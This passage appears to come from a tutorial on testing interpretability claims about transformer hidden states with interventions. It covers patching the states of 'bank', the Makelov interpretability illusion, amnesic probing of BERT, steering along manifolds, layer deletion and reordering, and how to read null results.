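| Money prompt with "bank" from the river prompt | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| Money prompt with "bank" from another money prompt | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Money prompt with a random change of the same length | 2.9 | 0.02 |
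| Money prompt with every state from the river prompt | −2.0 | 1.00 |

The last row is a check on the code. If every state after layer 8 comes from the river prompt, the remaining layers must produce the river prompt's output. Replacing only one state will usually change the output less, because attention can still take information about money from "loan" and the words after it.

$D$ would also fall if the model only lost the money sense. A neutral prompt, with "nap" instead of "loan", shows the value $D$ would then have. If that prompt gives 1.0, a fall to −0.5 means that the replacement also brought in the river sense. It also helps to look at the two scores separately, since $D$ stays the same if both drop equally.

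Mudarisov and colleagues found that changes in most directions have little effect on the prediction, so the random change is an easy control to pass. A real state of "bank" from another money prompt is a stricter control, because it shows how much changing the text affects the prediction when the sense stays the same.

| River state | Other money state | Random change | What the result suggests |
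|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small | Small | The model uses something that differs between the two senses |
| Large effect | Large | Small | The details of the text matter, whatever the sense |
| Large effect | Large | Large | Almost any disturbance has this effect |
| Small effect | Small | Small | Nothing yet, for reasons discussed below |

Even the first result doesn't show that the model uses the separation between the clusters, because the river state may differ from the money state in other ways. To test the separation, the analyst can add the average of the river cluster to the money state and subtract the average of the money cluster. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of how language models represent weekdays, changes states this way, which keeps whatever is particular to the prompt. If the shift has nearly as large an effect as the full replacement, the separation accounts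 for most of that effect.

The analyst should repeat the test at every layer. At layer 0 the effect must be zero, because "bank" has the same state in both prompts. After the last layer it must be zero again, because no attention remains to pass information from "bank" to the end of the prompt. Results from the layers in between can contradict a claim about timing. If clusters appear at layer 8 but $s$ is already 0.6 at layer 4, the states already differed at layer 4 in a way that affects the model's output. The difference may be used later than layer 5, because the replaced state stays in the running sum.

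The prediction directly after "bank" would be a poor output measure for late layers. Replacing the state of "bank" after the last layer replaces that whole prediction, so $s$ would be 1 whatever the clusters mean.

One pair of prompts proves little, so the analyst needs many pairs with different wording, in both directions. The analyst should use some pairs to choose the layer and the rest to test that choice.

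### A direction that works by an unused route

An analyst could search for the single direction whose replacement changes the output most, instead of using the cluster averages. Makelov and colleagues show how such a search can mislead. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three coordinates, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is $x$. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is always 0.

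The inputs 1 and 5 give the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing only the first state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with that of the second gives (3, 2, 1), and the network then outputs 5. This direction seems to hold the input, although the network normally passes the input through the third coordinate, which the replacement didn't change.

The direction combines a coordinate that varies but has no effect with one that could have an effect but never varies. The difference between the two states, (4, 0, 4), has no second component, so adding it would not activate the unused coordinate. For the same reason, shifting "bank" by the difference between cluster averages is safer than searching for a direction.

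Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. The model completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". They replaced activations at the last token with those from a prompt that gives the first two names in the opposite order, and measured the percentage by which this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

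| What they replaced at layer 8 | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All activations inside the feed-forward block | −8% |
| One direction inside the block, found by search | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% |
| One direction in the hidden state, found by search | 140.7% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing all the activations inside the feed-forward block slightly helped the model, yet one direction within them seemed to account for nearly half the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, replacing the whole state and replacing a single direction both worked. They argue that directions there are less prone to this error, which is encouraging for trajectory analysis, but it's still worth checking that replacing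 the whole state has a similar effect to replacing the direction.

Makelov et al. (2023) acknowledge that in the toy network the distinction between used and unused directions depends on the choice of coordinates. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to their wider argument.

### Removing a property

Another way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove that property from the states and observe what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's states just before it predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

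BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties they studied.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

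The evidence is good for parts of speech, where deleting random directions did little harm. It is weak for dependencies, because deleting 738 of 768 directions ruins the predictions even if the directions are random, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependencies are important too. When they gave the removed labels back and retrained the final prediction step, accuracy for dependencies recovered to only 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed other information.

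The result for phrases is the most useful for interpreting clusters. A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's performance.

These figures are for words that BERT could see, but it was trained mostly to fill in hidden ones. For hidden words, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random deletions. Removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3%. Phrase boundaries may therefore have a small effect on predicting hidden words. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them at the end can't test this. Their method also removes only what a linear classifier can find.

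*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed a property instead of removing it. This is closer to swapping one sense of "bank" for another, and it lets researchers predict something more specific than worse output.

### States that the model never produces

An intervention can create a state that no text would produce. The output then shows how the model reacts to an unfamiliar vector, which may differ from how it processes text.

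*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) tests whether a token's path returns to its usual course after its state is changed. The researchers recorded the last token's states in Llama 3.1 8B and found the two directions in which they varied most. They marked out a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of those two directions, converted each point back into a full state, and inserted it at a chosen layer. The prompt was "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

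After pushes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths recovered fairly well. After pushes at layer 0, they often ended far from the normal path, and pushes at layer 31 had even more drastic effects. The researchers suggest that the model may correct its own errors. However, in the conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the original positions at layers 0 and 7 and none at later layers. The two versions differ on layers 0, 15 and 23, so the claim needs to be tested again with more than one prompt.

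The inserted states are also very unusual. Each has its own values in only two directions and the average value in the other 4,094, so nearly everything specific to the prompt is gone. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that these changes may not show how the model responds to subtler ones, and propose adding noise or swapping states between texts instead.

A plot can also exaggerate the recovery. Suppose a push moves a state of length 10 by a distance of 4. If the state grows to length 40 while the distance stays at 4, the original and pushed paths will seem to rejoin on a plot that shows all the layers. The model has corrected the push only if the distance itself shrinks. Jaca and colleagues analyzed the parts of a layer separately and found that attention and the feed-forward block enlarge small changes, while normalization and residual connections counteract this.

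An untrained model is a useful control here too. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) describes a learned link between how perturbations spread and how the network is organized, including a relationship absent before training.

Even a straight line between two real states can pass through regions where the model has no states. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example using weekdays. When Llama 3.1 8B is asked questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, its states form seven clusters arranged in a circle.

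If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from the nearest day. Goodfire moved the model's states along such a line and along a curve through the clusters. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday and so on to Friday. The model also predicted tokens that aren't weekdays when its states were moved along the straight line.

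Goodfire then ran the test in reverse, searching for changes to the states that would move the output smoothly from day to day. The search didn't use the curve, but the changes it found followed a path similar in shape to the curve. This is better evidence than the circle alone that the arrangement of the states matters for the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the full article, extends the method to invented layouts that Llama learns from the prompt, including a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder. Curved steering could change one dimension of the cylinder independently of the other, while straight steering made the output jump between distant places.

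Weekdays are a favourable case because there are few of them and their order is known. Even so, part of the curve is assumed. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, for example, it is a smooth interpolation through seven averages, so the fitting method, rather than recorded states, determines the stretch between Monday and Tuesday. An analyst with only two clusters of states for "bank" has no curve to follow. Replacing one real state with another avoids the empty space between them, though a state from a sentence about a river may still be an unusual combination with a sentence about a loan.

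### Removing and reordering whole layers

In a strict pipeline, each layer needs the previous layer's output. Suppose the state is (1, 0, 0). Layer A adds 1 to the second coordinate if the first is positive, and layer B adds 1 to the third if the second is positive. Running A and then B gives (1, 1, 1), while the opposite order gives (1, 1, 0). If B depended on the first coordinate instead, both orders would give (1, 1, 1), because each layer only adds to the running sum and neither changes the first coordinate.

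In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia.

Lad and colleagues propose four stages, in which the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, builds features, turns these into candidate predictions, and sharpens the prediction. The deletions support only the claim that the early and late layers differ from the middle ones. The rest depends on observations such as attention to nearby tokens and logit-lens readings. The researchers say the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

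Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed more layers at a time, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. They left the first and last layers in place and either skipped, reversed or shuffled the middle ones, or ran them in parallel and averaged their outputs. Performance fell gradually as they changed more layers. Reversing or shuffling the layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers still contributed when they received states from a different layer than usual.

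Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was the most harmful change. The middle layers therefore don't all do the same thing, even though their order is somewhat flexible. Order mattered most for mathematical and reasoning tasks, and scores fell steeply on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. These results are hard to reconcile with a single strict sequence for all text, but particular tasks could still have their own sequences, which an average over many tokens could hide.

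### How models use their later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at what each layer contributes to the ones after it. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measured the relative change in each later layer's update:

$$\frac{\|u^l - \bar{u}^l\|}{\|u^l\|}$$

Here $u^l$ is the normal update and $\bar{u}^l$ is the update after the skip. For example, if the update changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. They took the largest change over all positions and problems so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up.

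Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates strongly, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. The late layers still mattered for the prediction at their own position, but skipping them only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. In the "bank" test, replacing a state in the second half may therefore do nothing, even if that state contains the word's sense, because later positions no longer use it.

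They also replaced the states of individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B with an average state. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and hardly any did afterwards. If the model had solved the steps one after another across its layers, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until later layers. In tests with 20 examples at each level of difficulty, harder maths problems and questions that combine more facts didn't shift the important layers towards the end either.

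This is evidence against Pandey and colleagues' reading of a longer or more sharply bent path as a sign of more reasoning steps. However, it is a null result from a small number of examples. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this kind of processing.

### When nothing changes

Suppose replacing the state of "bank" at layer 8 gives an $s$ of about 0. The model may not use the separation, but there are other explanations. Later words may take the sense directly from "loan". Other layers may compensate, as when a normally inactive part takes over after a researcher disables another. The model may also use the sense at another layer, or for a purpose that the scores for "manager" and "water" don't measure.

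Copies can be enough to hide an effect completely. For example, a model might store the value 5 in two places and output the larger value. Changing either one to 1 leaves the output at 5, although the model uses both. Changing both lowers the output to 1. In the "bank" test, the analyst can look for copies by also replacing the states of "loan" and the words between it and "bank". If this changes the output while replacing "bank" alone doesn't, the information was available in those other states.

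A null result is most informative when it limits how large the effect could be. If 100 independent pairs of prompts give an average $s$ of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01, an average effect above about 0.03 is unlikely for that token, layer and output measure, though the model could still use the sense of "bank" at layer 4.
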